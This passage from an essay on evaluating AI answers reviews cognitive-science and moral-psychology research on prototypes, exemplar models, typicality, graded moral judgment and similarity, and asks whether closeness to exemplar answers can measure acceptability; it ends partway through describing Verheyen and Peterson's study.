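Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, built a general theory of concepts around convexity. A conceptual space is a geometric map in which distance stands for dissimilarity and concepts are regions. Its axes are qualities along which people compare things, such as the pitch and loudness of sounds. Gärdenfors claims that natural concepts, those people find useful for learning and communicating, occupy convex regions. If two shades are both red, for example, every shade between them should be red too. The philosopher Martin Peterson has applied similar geometry to moral cases.

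If the set of acceptable answers were convex, everything between two acceptable answers would also be acceptable, so an evaluator could infer a good deal from a few exemplars. Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that the theory of conceptual spaces gives no reason to assume convexity. Prototypes explain why some members of a category are more typical than others, but they require only that the category be star-shaped, meaning that everything between the prototype and any member also belongs to it. Much of the evidence for convexity comes from perception, especially color, and concepts in other domains may have different shapes.

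Hernández-Conde adds that even straight-line distance does not guarantee convexity if some categories count for more than others. Suppose one prototype lies at 0 on a line and another at 3, and distances to the second count double. A case at 1 joins the first category and a case at 4 joins the second. A case at 7 joins the first again, because it is 7 from the first prototype, while its distance of 4 from the second counts as 8. The first category is therefore not convex, since it includes 1 and 7 but not 4.

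In the reply *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts most of the geometry but denies that it refutes the theory. Convexity is meant to be a prediction that could turn out false, and Gärdenfors knows of no psychological data that support weighting categories in this way.

The two also disagree about swans, which are black or white but not the colors in between. Gärdenfors answers that color does not determine whether a bird is a swan, so people would call a yellow bird a swan if it resembled one in every other respect. His answer is plausible, but it shows that the prediction depends heavily on which features are included in the space. Evaluators cannot yet choose those features for advice with much confidence, so the convexity of acceptable answers is at best a hypothesis to test.

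### The exemplar model: comparing with stored cases

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed an exemplar model as a rival, with stored cases in place of averages. Robert Nosofsky developed it into the generalized context model, which has three steps:

$$d_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|^r\Big)^{1/r},\qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}},\qquad P(A\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in A}s_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in A}s_{ij}+\sum_{j\in B}s_{ij}}$$

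The first formula gives the distance between a new case $i$ and a stored case $j$ by adding up their differences on each feature $k$, multiplied by an attention weight $w_k$ for how much that feature matters. Setting $r$ to 1 gives city-block distance, and 2 gives straight-line distance. The second formula turns distance into similarity, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly as distance grows, at a rate that depends on $c$. The third gives the probability that a person puts the case in category $A$ rather than $B$, which is the case's total similarity to the members of $A$ divided by its total similarity to all the stored cases.

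Suppose that a café's customers like tea served at 5 °C or 65 °C, and send it back at 30 °C or 40 °C. The good and bad temperatures both average 35 °C, so the prototype model cannot distinguish them. In the exemplar model, let temperature be the only feature and let $c$ be 0.1 per degree. A cup at 60 °C then has a total similarity of 0.61 to the good cups and 0.19 to the bad ones, which gives it a 77% chance of being classified as good. A cup at 35 °C has only an 8% chance. The exemplar model can represent two separate ranges of good temperatures because it doesn't average them.

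The maximum-similarity score for answers has the same advantage, but it depends only on the closest exemplar, whereas in Nosofsky's model many moderately similar exemplars can together outweigh one very close one.

The attention weights set how much each feature affects the classification. If the color of the cup has a weight of zero, it has no effect. A heavy weight stretches the space along that axis, so a small difference in color puts two cups far apart. Nosofsky shows in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988) that city-block distance combined with exponential decay gives a multiplicative rule like Medin and Schaffer's. Each feature contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two cases is the product of these numbers. If two cases score 0.99 on nine features and 0.05 on the tenth, their similarity is about 0.05,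 although the ten numbers average 0.90.

Under a multiplicative rule, one decisive difference can therefore outweigh many small resemblances, as it must in a score for advice when "not" is the only word that has changed. For example, if one new case matches one stored case on all four features and another on none, and a second new case matches each stored case on two, both new cases have four matches in total. But if every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the first has a total similarity of about 1.00 and the second only 0.08. In four experiments, people's learning and classification fitted the predictions of a multiplicative rule better than those of a rule that adds up matches.

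The right weights are hard to find. Psychologists usually estimate them from people's classifications, and they can change with the task. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that such shifts of attention let one exemplar model reproduce behavior that other researchers had attributed to rules or prototypes. This flexibility makes the model powerful, but similarity then doesn't explain a classification unless we know why people attended to those features. An evaluator who calculates cosines from a ready-made embedding model in effect accepts one set of weights for every question.

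A model can also give each category several prototypes, instead of using a single average or storing every case. Nosofsky proved in *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* that such a model includes Medin and Schaffer's as a special case, in which each prototype stands for a single stored case. For the tea, two prototypes at 5 °C and 65 °C would be enough. An evaluator could likewise average the good answers in each cluster separately, but would have to decide how many clusters there are.

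### Typical examples of odd numbers

All these models explain typicality by similarity, but having typical members doesn't prove that a category has graded membership. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) repeated Rosch's rating experiment with sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables, and added four categories with clear definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People gave graded ratings for all eight categories. Laurence and Margolis report that people rated 8 a better even number than 34. In a second experiment, people were also faster to confirm typical members of the well-defined categories than atypical ones.

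Armstrong and colleagues checked whether participants really thought that 8 was more even than 34 by asking new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Everyone said that a number is either even or it isn't, and many said much the same about fruit. The same people then gave graded ratings for every category. So neither graded ratings nor faster responses can show that a category has graded membership, because both also occur when people know that it does not.

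Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have both a core, which determines membership, and a quicker procedure for identifying likely members. Gray hair and a habit of baking cookies help us guess who is a grandmother, but a woman is a grandmother because she has a grandchild. Laurence and Margolis object that this brings back the problem of definitions, since nobody has found a core for most everyday concepts. They still distinguish evidence of membership from what makes something a member. On their view, typicality ratings may well reveal a mental prototype, but the prototype may be only a collection of useful signs of membership.

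### When similarity and membership come apart

If typicality and membership both depend on similarity, then whatever makes an object more similar to a category's members should also make it more likely to belong. Lance Rips reported counterexamples in 1989. In one experiment, he asked people about a round object whose diameter was halfway between those of the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could imagine. People judged the object more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. Pizzas can vary in size, whereas mints make all quarters the same size. People used that knowledge to judge what the object was, but it had little effect on their judgments of similarity.

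Another experiment used a story about a birdlike creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to toxic waste. People judged the creature more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird. This result is less secure than the one about the pizza, because when other psychologists reused the story, many participants judged that the creature had become an insect.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, tries to keep typicality and membership together. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are certainly birds, and some theorists had concluded that typicality and membership must have different sources. Hampton replies that they can be two functions of the same similarity $s$. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises, while membership stays near 0, climbs around a threshold and then levels off near 1:

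$$T=a+bs,\qquad M=\Phi\Big(\frac{s-\theta}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $b$ is positive, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the borderline region. Suppose $\theta$ is 5 and $\sigma$ is 1. A penguin with a similarity of 8 and a robin with a similarity of 10 both have a membership above 0.99, though the robin is clearly more typical. A case with a similarity of 5 has a membership of 0.5. An evaluator needs a model like this to treat acceptability as a threshold on closeness.

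The model fits a large set of ordinary categories well. Hampton applied it to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items in 17 categories, using the proportion of "yes" answers as the measure of membership. That proportion rose with typicality roughly as the curve predicts. But this does not show whether each student thinks of membership as graded. The proportion would rise just as smoothly if every student had a sharp border in mind but they put it in different places.

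There are also exceptions, some of which Hampton found. People rate whales as more typical of fish, and seahorses as less typical, than their judgments of membership would predict. They defer to biology when deciding what is a fish but go by resemblance when rating typicality. Human-made things fit the model better. As experimenters replaced a church's features with those of an art gallery, people became steadily less likely to call it a church and more likely to call it a gallery. They were reluctant to accept a mixture of two animals as either animal. The 2007 paper mentions Rips's results as a known objection and leaves them aside.

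Even for human-made things, a single fixed distance cannot account for all the judgments. Hampton found that 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of another group agreed that it is "a machine that is also a vehicle", even though anything that fits the second description must be a vehicle. The word "machine" probably made people think of features that lifts share with cars, so lifts seemed more like vehicles. Lawrence Barsalou also found that, for some categories, the best examples are those closest to an ideal rather than to an average.

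Typicality ratings alone are therefore poor evidence for an exemplar-distance score. Some answers would probably seem more typical of good advice than others even if acceptability were all-or-nothing, like being an even number, or depended on a fact that barely affects resemblance. To test whether acceptability depends on closeness to an exemplar, a researcher would have to ask about acceptability separately and compare answers that closely resemble an exemplar but differ from it in one morally important respect. Typicality and membership are already separate questions in law. Some cases of receiving stolen goods are more typical than others, but a jury should not acquit a defendant who meets all three conditions merely because the case is unusual.

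## Whether moral judgments have typical cases and degrees

A moral judgment can combine answers to several questions. Suppose people rate actions from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 7 ("extremely wrong"). A high rating could mean that an action is a typical wrong, that it is a serious one, or that the rater feels sure it is wrong. A high average could also mean that many raters agree.

How typical a wrong is, how serious it is, how sure people are that it is wrong, and how much they agree can all vary separately. Picking a pocket is a more typical theft than secretly replacing a museum's paintings with copies, but it is less serious. Most people are sure that eating a colleague's lunch is wrong but don't think it matters much. Two people can be equally sure of their views on eating meat and disagree completely. If half of a group rates eating meat 1 on a 7-point scale and the other half rates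 it 7, the average is 4, the same as if everyone were undecided and chose the midpoint.

A score based on distance from exemplars is useful only if it tracks typicality, seriousness, sureness or agreement, and that property tracks acceptability, or moral permissibility. Typicality is unreliable on its own, since people judge some odd numbers more typical than others even though all are equally odd. Seriousness ranks only wrongs, so it can't rank acceptable answers. Sureness and agreement look more promising, because a high score could then mean that people would probably accept the answer. That would make the score a prediction of people's verdicts, which may be all an evaluator can hope for.

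Psychologists have often mixed these questions too. Malle's review *Moral Judgments* (2021) separates four kinds of judgment: whether something is good or bad, whether it is permissible, whether it was morally wrong, and how much blame someone deserves. In one experiment, people considered a runaway train that would kill five people unless someone switched it to a track where it would kill one. In one group, 65% said that switching was permissible. In another, 49% called it morally wrong, more than the 35% we might expect from the first group's answers. The second group judged a choice that the person had already made, which may explain some of the gap. A score for answers should presumably track permissibility, but most research on moral categories measured something else.

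### The case for moral prototypes

In *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, first published in 1993, Stich (2012) asks why philosophers have had so little success defining moral concepts. Their usual method is to propose a definition and look for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates replies that nobody should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. Stich uses the same method with students, asking why people may farm pigs for food but not babies. The students mention a baby's potential to become rational, then its membership of our species. Stich has a counterexample to each answer. For example, if Icelanders turned out to be a separate species, it would still be wrong to eat them.

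The students are sure of their verdicts but cannot find the condition that separates the cases. Stich suggests there may be no such condition. If moral concepts are like other concepts psychologists have studied, people may store them as prototypes or exemplars, which would also explain why moral teachers prefer parables to definitions.

Stich offered this as a conjecture and knew of no experiments on concepts such as justice. He also allowed that people may apply complicated rules without being aware of them, as they do with grammar. Few English speakers can say why "the red big balloon" sounds odd, but they follow a rule about adjective order. So the students' failure to state a condition is only weak evidence that none exists. Evidence about fruit and furniture doesn't settle the matter either. When James Hampton tested abstract concepts in 1981, "crime" had a prototype structure but "belief"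 did not.

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that children learn moral categories from examples, much as an artificial neural network learns to sort labeled pictures. The network forms regions in an internal space without being given a rule. Typical cases, or prototypes, lie near the middle of each region. On his view, moral arguments are mainly about which prototype a case fits. Both sides of the abortion debate have a prototype of a defenseless person and one of a cluster of cells, but they disagree about which an early fetus resembles more.

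This is the closest thing in philosophy to a theory behind the exemplar-distance score. But the abortion example shows a problem. If two people share their prototypes and still disagree about which one a case is closer to, their moral disagreement is about how to measure distance. An evaluator who picks an embedding model then takes a side in that disagreement without giving a reason.

### Lies with something missing

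The best-known experiment on the prototype structure of a morally loaded word is about lying. Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype Semantics*, proposed that in a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these elements being present or absent. In the story with all three, someone who has eaten a cake denies it. In another, a guest thanks the hostess for a terrific party after a dismal evening, without expecting her to believe it. The guest knows the statement is false but does not intend to deceive.

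People said whether the character in each story had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the answers into a scale from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with "can't tell" in the middle. If the prototype theory is right, a story should score higher than any story that has only some of its elements. The eight stories give 19 such pairs. In all 19, most people gave the higher score to the story with more elements, and 18 of these results were significant at the 0.01 level. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by the intent to deceive and then actual falsity.

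The 19 out of 19 result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Coleman and Kay excluded anyone who misjudged the complete lie or the plainly honest story, and 13 of the 19 pairs include one of those two stories. The other six pairs, which compare a story with two elements to a story with one, also came out as predicted, so the main finding holds.

In these stories, adding an element never made a statement less of a lie. A distance score works only if features behave this way, and philosophers dispute whether moral features do or whether their effect can reverse with context. But the study didn't ask whether the lies were wrong, and many people would say that the dinner guest was right to lie. Its scale also combines people's own verdicts with how far they expect others to agree. Someone who thinks a statement was completely a lie may still answer "a lie, but I'm not too sure others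 would agree", which scores a 5. So the scores show how doubtful people were about the partial cases, and are only indirect evidence that lying comes in degrees.

The importance of each element may also depend on the language. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, translated the stories and analyzed 102 people's answers about the Indonesian word *bohong*. Actual falsity mattered more than the speaker's belief, whereas studies in English, Spanish and Arabic had found belief most important. If this holds up, an evaluator would need different weights for different languages, even for a concept as basic as lying.

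Some researchers argue that, even in English, a statement must actually be false to be a lie. In 2015, John and Angelo Turri concluded that a dishonest speaker whose statement turns out to be true has only tried to lie. *Does lying require objective falsity?* reports three experiments against this view and argues that others had misread the earlier findings. The dispute matters here because a genuine prototype concept has no necessary conditions. If the Turris are right, falsity is a necessary condition for lying, and a true statement is not a lie even if it resembles one in every other way.

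### Whether all wrongs resemble harm

*The Prototype Model of Blame* (Schein and Gray, 2014) proposes one prototype for all wrongdoing, an intentional agent who harms a suffering victim. Murder fits this prototype well, so people condemn it readily. When people assign blame, they use the same prototype but give more weight to the agent's intention and less to the victim's suffering.

Schein and Gray wrote the paper in reply to a theory that people assign blame in steps, asking first whether someone caused the event, then whether it was intentional, and then whether there was a good reason for it. Schein and Gray argue that people also reason in the other direction. When they see suffering, they look for someone to blame, and when they think an act is wrong, they see victims. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some Americans told pollsters that Barack Obama was to blame for the government's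 poor response, although he did not become president until 2009. Partisanship or a bad memory could explain that answer just as well. People also put less blame on wrongdoers who have suffered in the past, even if the suffering had nothing to do with the offense. Schein and Gray think this is because someone who fits the role of victim no longer fits the role of villain.

Raters may say an answer causes harm because they already dislike it. If so, an evaluator can't safely build a distance measure by asking them which answers cause harm.

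In *Representations of moral violations*, Landy (2016) distinguishes which acts people count as moral violations from what features they think such acts have. Landy ran three studies, each with about 250 Americans, on 25 acts that earlier raters had found about equally wrong. The acts were violations of care, fairness, authority, loyalty or sanctity. People rated how wrong each act was, whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone had agreed to allow it, and whether its bad effects were inherent to it or depended on circumstances.

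Conservatives tended to rate violations of authority, loyalty and sanctity as more wrong than liberals did (correlations of 0.23 to 0.27 in the first study), but not violations of care (−0.08). They were also more likely to say that those acts would be wrong anywhere and had built-in bad effects. Landy concludes that people largely agree on what moral violations are like but disagree about which acts are violations.

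The correlations are small, and Landy did not measure typicality, so the studies don't show that moral violations have a prototype. They are relevant to the harm template, though. In the third, people who rated a group of acts as more wrong were only somewhat more likely to see built-in harm in it (an average correlation of 0.32). Unreliable ratings lower correlations, but wrongness and perceived harm still don't seem to be the same thing.

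Critics of the template have mostly used violations of purity, such as sacrilege or deviant sex. If people judged these wrong because they resembled harm, they should judge larger violations more harshly, as they do with harm. Rottman and Young (2019) tested this in *Specks of Dirt and Tons of Pain* with 426 adults. They described harm and purity transgressions in low and high doses, using the same pairs of words for both ("occasionally" and "regularly", or "millimeter" and "centimeter"). Dose affected judgments of purity violations less than judgments of harm.

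The evidence about intentions is less clear. Several studies found that an innocent intention excuses an accidental harm more than an accidental purity violation, and *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* confirmed this in a preregistered experiment. But purity violations in these experiments tend to be weirder than harmful acts. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) notes that studies with better controls found a smaller difference or none.

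There may be several prototypes instead of one. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, told 372 people about something a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do something else. Participants thought someone who had acted unfairly was 63% likely to commit another violation of fairness and 52% likely to commit a violation of care. On a map based on these judgments, violations of care, fairness, authority and loyalty were fairly close to each other, and purity was far away. Participants thought purity violations predicted each other (36%) no better than purity and care violations did (37%). These are guesses about people's behavior and not ratings of how similar the acts are, but they give little reason to expect one purity exemplar to help in recognizing another.

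Dimakis, in *Perceiving Different Types of Bad People*, found something similar for character. People sorted bad traits into types, such as the narcissist, the bigot and the abuser. Dimakis then compared models that predict which other bad traits people expect someone to have. Models with several prototypes did better than models with dimensions alone, but the best model combined the prototypes with a single scale of badness. People seem to use both typicality and seriousness, so a score based only on resemblance would miss some of what they judge.

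### Context, theories and rules

Some psychologists doubt that moral categories have stable prototypes. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, compare "morally wrong" to the category "things to pack into a suitcase". People work out what belongs in that category when they need to pack, rather than consulting a fixed list, and they get better at it if they travel often. In the same way, people judge an act wrong in a particular situation and with a particular purpose, and repetition makes some of these judgments automatic. On this view, murder seems to belong to a fixed category because people have classed it as wrong so often.

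McHugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading about a worn-out basketball, where the fact was less relevant. If the relevance of moral features also depends on context, an evaluator can't fix their weights in advance. This is a bigger problem for pooled exemplars than for per-prompt ones, which at least share the question's context.

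The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. In its main example, people often insist that harmless taboo acts are wrong but can't say why. McHugh and colleagues' explanation is that people have learned to call such acts wrong but have rarely discussed them. That's plausible, but people might be just as unable to explain their judgments if they made them by comparing new cases with stored ones. McHugh and colleagues also accept that people's judgments are fairly consistent in practice, and that consistency may be enough for a score that covers only familiar questions.

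Park argues in *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts* that moral concepts contain theories as well as prototypes. Someone's prototype of right action might include generosity and obeying the law, and a deeper principle, such as obeying God or maximizing happiness, would explain why those features belong. In *The definition of lie*, Sweetser (2012) similarly traces the meaning of "lie" to people's everyday assumptions about how they exchange information.

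Park's evidence includes an experiment about a property developer who owns polluted land. In one version, the developer pays for 40% of the cleanup and builds homes there. In another, the developer sells the land to a lesser-known company, which builds homes without cleaning it up. People judged the developer less unethical in the second version, although the residents ended up on dirtier land. Park infers that people apply the principle that direct causes deserve more blame than indirect ones.

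A prototype theorist could reply that "caused the harm directly" is just another feature with a heavy weight, so the experiment doesn't show how people store this knowledge. It does suggest that people may judge a chatbot's advice too leniently, because the harm from bad advice usually comes through what the user does with it, which makes the chatbot an indirect cause.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people learn moral rules, and do it in a statistically sensible way. In experiments with colleagues, Nichols showed people examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and asked what else it covered. If everyone in the examples had actively done the forbidden thing, people inferred that the rule was only about doing it. If some had merely let it continue, people inferred a wider rule. Suppose that the narrow rule forbids $N$ kinds of act and the wide rule forbids those and others,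 $W$ in total, and that the examples are a random sample of violations. If all $n$ examples fit the narrow rule, then

$$\frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{narrow rule})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{wide rule})}=\Big(\frac{W}{N}\Big)^n$$

If the wide rule forbids twice as many kinds of act as the narrow one, three examples favor the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and five favor it by 32 to 1.

A simple exemplar model predicts something different. In Nosofsky's model, each new example of active wrongdoing slightly increases the total similarity between the stored wrongs and a case of letting something happen, so that case becomes more likely to count as wrong. For someone inferring a rule, the same examples make the case less likely to count as wrong. An evaluator who collects good answers and measures distances to them ignores this evidence from the kinds of cases the examples leave out.

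### Whether acceptability comes in degrees

People are much more likely to speak of degrees of badness than of degrees of permissibility. Malle searched a billion-word collection of American English for phrases that imply degrees, such as "how bad" or "more permissible". "Bad" occurred 216 times as often in such phrases as in all-or-nothing ones. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. This suggests that people usually treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter, but that judgment could still have a graded basis, as an exam pass depends on a mark.

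There is good evidence that people represent the seriousness of wrongs as a quantity. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude* (2017), people saw all 190 pairs from a set of 20 violations and decided which violation in each pair was worse. Their response times showed two patterns that also appear when people compare sizes or numbers. People answer faster when the two things are further apart on the scale. They also answer faster when the question matches the pair's end of the scale, so they pick the larger of two large animals faster than the larger of two small ones.

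Putting numbers on seriousness is harder. In *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026), ordinary rating scales gave the absurd result in the title. People seem to rate an act relative to others that come to mind, so a 7 for a prank may mean only that it was terrible for a prank. The absurd results disappeared when people compared each act with a stated benchmark. The method also mattered in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, which tested whether people think it less wrong to cause something bad as a side effect than as a means to an end. The difference appeared for roughly half of the violations when people rated acts, and for all of them when people had to choose the worse of two acts.

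Evaluators can miscalibrate a score if they pool human ratings from different questions, because a 4 out of 5 for advice about a parking fine may not mean the same as a 4 for advice about child custody. Asking people to compare two answers to the same question avoids this problem.

Philosophers disagree about whether permissibility comes in degrees. The common view is that an act is either right or wrong, although some wrongs are more serious than others. Thomas Hurka defends a version of this view and adds that some right acts are more importantly right. Keeping a promise to drive someone to hospital is more important than keeping a promise to return a book, but both acts are right. On this view, a score could rank answers by importance or seriousness, but deciding whether an answer is right or wrong would still require a separate test.

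Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, thinks there is no line between right and wrong acts. Suppose we had a duty to give away 10% of our income. Raising a gift from 9% to 10% would then turn a wrong act into a right one, while raising it from 10% to 11% would not, though each increase might do the same amount of good. Norcross concludes that acts are only better or worse than the alternatives. A graded score would fit this view well, but it would measure goodness rather than acceptability, which would not exist on this view.

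Martin Peterson argues that rightness itself comes in degrees when moral considerations conflict. He would call a policy partly right if it produced the most well-being but also a lot of inequality. A score of 0.6 could then be a degree of rightness. An objection is that someone making a decision needs to know whether she may choose the policy, and she can't learn that from a score of 0.6. If she must choose the option with the highest degree of rightness, then every lower-scoring option is impermissible, and there is again a sharp line between what she may and may not choose.

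The view that suits evaluators best is that permissibility is a threshold. If $v(a)$ is how good an answer is on some graded scale, then

$$a\text{ is acceptable if and only if }v(a)\ge\tau$$

A strict utilitarian sets $\tau$ at the value of the best available option, so only the best answer is acceptable. Other people accept any answer that is good enough. Some experimental results are consistent with a threshold. According to *Which Matters More* (2025), people find it less acceptable to sacrifice some lives to save others as the number of deaths approaches the number saved. As with Hampton's data, however, an average can change smoothly even if each person has a sharp limit.

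The threshold also has to vary with the question. "Wait a few days and see how you feel" may be good enough for someone who is unsure about a haircut, but not for someone with chest pains. So a single cut-off on closeness would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others, even if closeness tracked $v$ perfectly. A threshold may also be the wrong model for acts that break a rule. Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon found that people can judge that someone broke a moral rule but did nothing wrong overall, because there was a good enough reason. Breaking the rule looks like a yes-or-no matter, while the strength of the reason can come in degrees, and a distance score combines the two in one number.

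### Why typical wrongs say little about good answers

Nearly all of these studies are about wrongs. They examine what makes something a lie, which acts are violations and how serious they are, while a score based on good exemplars depends on what makes an answer acceptable. Malle notes that researchers have studied positive moral judgments far less often than negative ones. *Separate and unequal*, published in 2026, covers both good and bad behavior, but its participants gave their impressions of the people involved rather than judging whether the behavior was permissible.

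Most of the existing evidence on the good side is about admirable people. In the 1990s and 2000s, Lawrence Walker and colleagues asked people to describe highly moral individuals, and Park draws on this work to sketch a prototype of right action that includes generosity, friendliness and preventing harm. Walker and a colleague also found that people describe a very just person, a very brave person and a very caring person differently, which suggests that admirable conduct forms several clusters. But many permissible acts, such as going for a walk, are not admirable.

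A prototype of wrongdoing doesn't imply a prototype of acceptable conduct. Suppose we could arrange acts on a line from 0 to 10 and those between 4 and 6 were wrong. The wrong acts would cluster around a typical case at 5, while the acceptable acts would lie on both sides of them, like the café's good cups of cold and hot tea. If "acceptable" just means "not wrong", we have no reason to expect acceptable answers to be near each other.

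The opposite pattern is also possible. The psychologists Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2017 that good things are generally more alike than bad ones, because there is often one good range between too much and too little. A room can be too hot or too cold, and a friend can be too blunt or too flattering. Aristotle said much the same about virtue. If acceptable answers were like this, they would cluster around the exemplars, and closeness to them would be informative. But the psychologists' argument is about things people evaluate positively, not everything permissible. Advice also varies in more than one way, so Ana's friend could get the tone right and still choose between very different things to say.

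For now, the research gives more support to comparing answers with bad exemplars than with good ones, since most of the evidence for prototypes is about wrongs. This favors the version of the score that subtracts an answer's similarity to known bad answers. But the evaluator would need many kinds of bad exemplars, and a new kind of bad answer might resemble none of them. How much the good exemplars add probably depends on the question. Almost every acceptable reply to someone with severe chest pains says to call an ambulance, so an answer far from the good exemplars is likely to be bad. For Ana's friend, it is much easier to list what would be wrong, such as mocking her or pretending to have read the book, than to list everything he might reasonably do.

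## Whether people share a sense of moral similarity

To find out whether acceptable answers cluster, an evaluator needs a measure of how similar answers are. Word overlap and ready-made embeddings often get this wrong. The evaluator could instead ask people how morally similar two cases are and build the measure from their ratings, but that works only if people understand the question in roughly the same way.

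### Similar in what respect?

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is uninformative unless we say in what respect. In his example, which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may compare them by shape and color, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner.

The same is true of advice. Suppose a chatbot suggests telling Ana, the friend who has written a poor novel, that the book is hopeless. This answer resembles a good exemplar in its honesty, but it resembles mockery in how much it would hurt her. An evaluator can't measure the answer's distance from the exemplar without deciding how much each resemblance matters.

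The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied to Goodman in 1993. They agreed that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that people settle on those respects while making a comparison. For instance, people described the same ambiguous drawing differently depending on which other drawing they compared it with. So judgments of similarity need not be arbitrary, even when nobody has specified a respect. But if the respects change from one pair to the next, a map with fixed axes may not fit the judgments.

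Amos Tversky had raised a separate difficulty in 1977. The distance from one point to another is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features:

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

The similarity of $a$ to $b$ rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has. When people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they give more weight to the features that only $a$ has than to those that only $b$ has, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose North Korea and China share 5 features, North Korea has 2 of its own, and China has 10 of its own because people know more about it. If $f$ counts features and the weights are 1 for shared features, 0.8 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, North Korea's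 similarity to China is 5 − 1.6 − 2 = 1.4. China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 8 − 0.4 = −3.4.

An answer can differ from an exemplar by adding something or by leaving something out. BERTScore's precision falls with additions and its recall falls with omissions, but the usual final score weights them equally. In OpenAI's refund example, the only fault was an added sentence. If a chatbot left the crisis line out of a reply to someone in distress, the fault would be an omission. An evaluator could weight precision and recall differently, but the right weights would vary between questions.

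Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if $a$ is near $b$ and $b$ is near $c$, then $a$ can't be very far from $c$. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common. Moral similarity can violate the inequality too. Hiding a diagnosis from a frightened patient is like lying about a surprise party, because both are well-meant deceptions. It is also like hiding safety data from volunteers in a drug trial, because both keep people ignorant of risks to their health. But lying about the party is not much like hiding the safety data.

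### Peterson's geometric method

Martin Peterson, the philosopher who holds that rightness comes in degrees, has tried to draw moral conclusions from judgments of similarity. In a short article in Swedish, Peterson (2017) recommends the method for problems in applied ethics and credits Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces as the inspiration. Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology* gives the full account. Lokhorst (2018), in a review of the book, quotes its four steps, which amount to this:

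1. Find paradigm cases, in which there is little or no doubt about what someone ought to do and why.
2. For each paradigm case, name the principle that best accounts for the verdict.
3. Compare all the cases, including the doubtful ones, for moral similarity.
4. Apply to each case the principle of the nearest paradigm case.

The last step divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, as in the prototype model of categories. Peterson uses five principles, and each sets a condition that an action must meet to be right:

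| Principle | An action is right only if… |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | no alternative has a larger surplus of benefits over costs for everyone it affects |
| Precautionary | people take reasonable precautions against uncertain but non-negligible threats |
| Sustainability | it does not significantly deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term |
| Autonomy | it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people it affects |
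| Fairness | it does not lead to unfair inequalities among the people it affects |

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to ship a heart monitor with a battery that nobody has tested in cold weather. If the most similar paradigm is the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after a launch in cold weather, the precautionary principle governs the case and the other four principles get no weight.

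Shea (2019), in another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, describes two ways of choosing a paradigm case. One is to pick the case we have good reason to consider most typical. The other is to take several cases to which the principle clearly applies and average their positions, as a prototype model would. Peterson also allows a principle to have several paradigm cases, so the regions of different principles can overlap. An action in an overlap can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

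In 2019 Peterson proposed using the method to align AI systems with human values. One common approach is to give a system a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and have it choose the action that scores best. Peterson's system would instead compare its situation with paradigm cases and apply the principle of the nearest. Designers would not need to specify a utility function in advance or decide which general theory of ethics is true.

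That advantage is smaller than it seems, because a system that applies the cost-benefit principle has to put a value on the benefits and costs. The designers would avoid a utility function only in situations covered by the other principles, and those principles contain words such as "reasonable" and "unfair" that somebody must interpret.

### Ten cases and 475 engineering students

In the surveys reported in Peterson's book, each person compared a few pairs of cases. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, ran a larger test with 475 students in an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. They used ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each principle, and avoided obvious resemblances within each pair. The two autonomy cases, for example, were about internet censorship in China and fracking in a Texas town.

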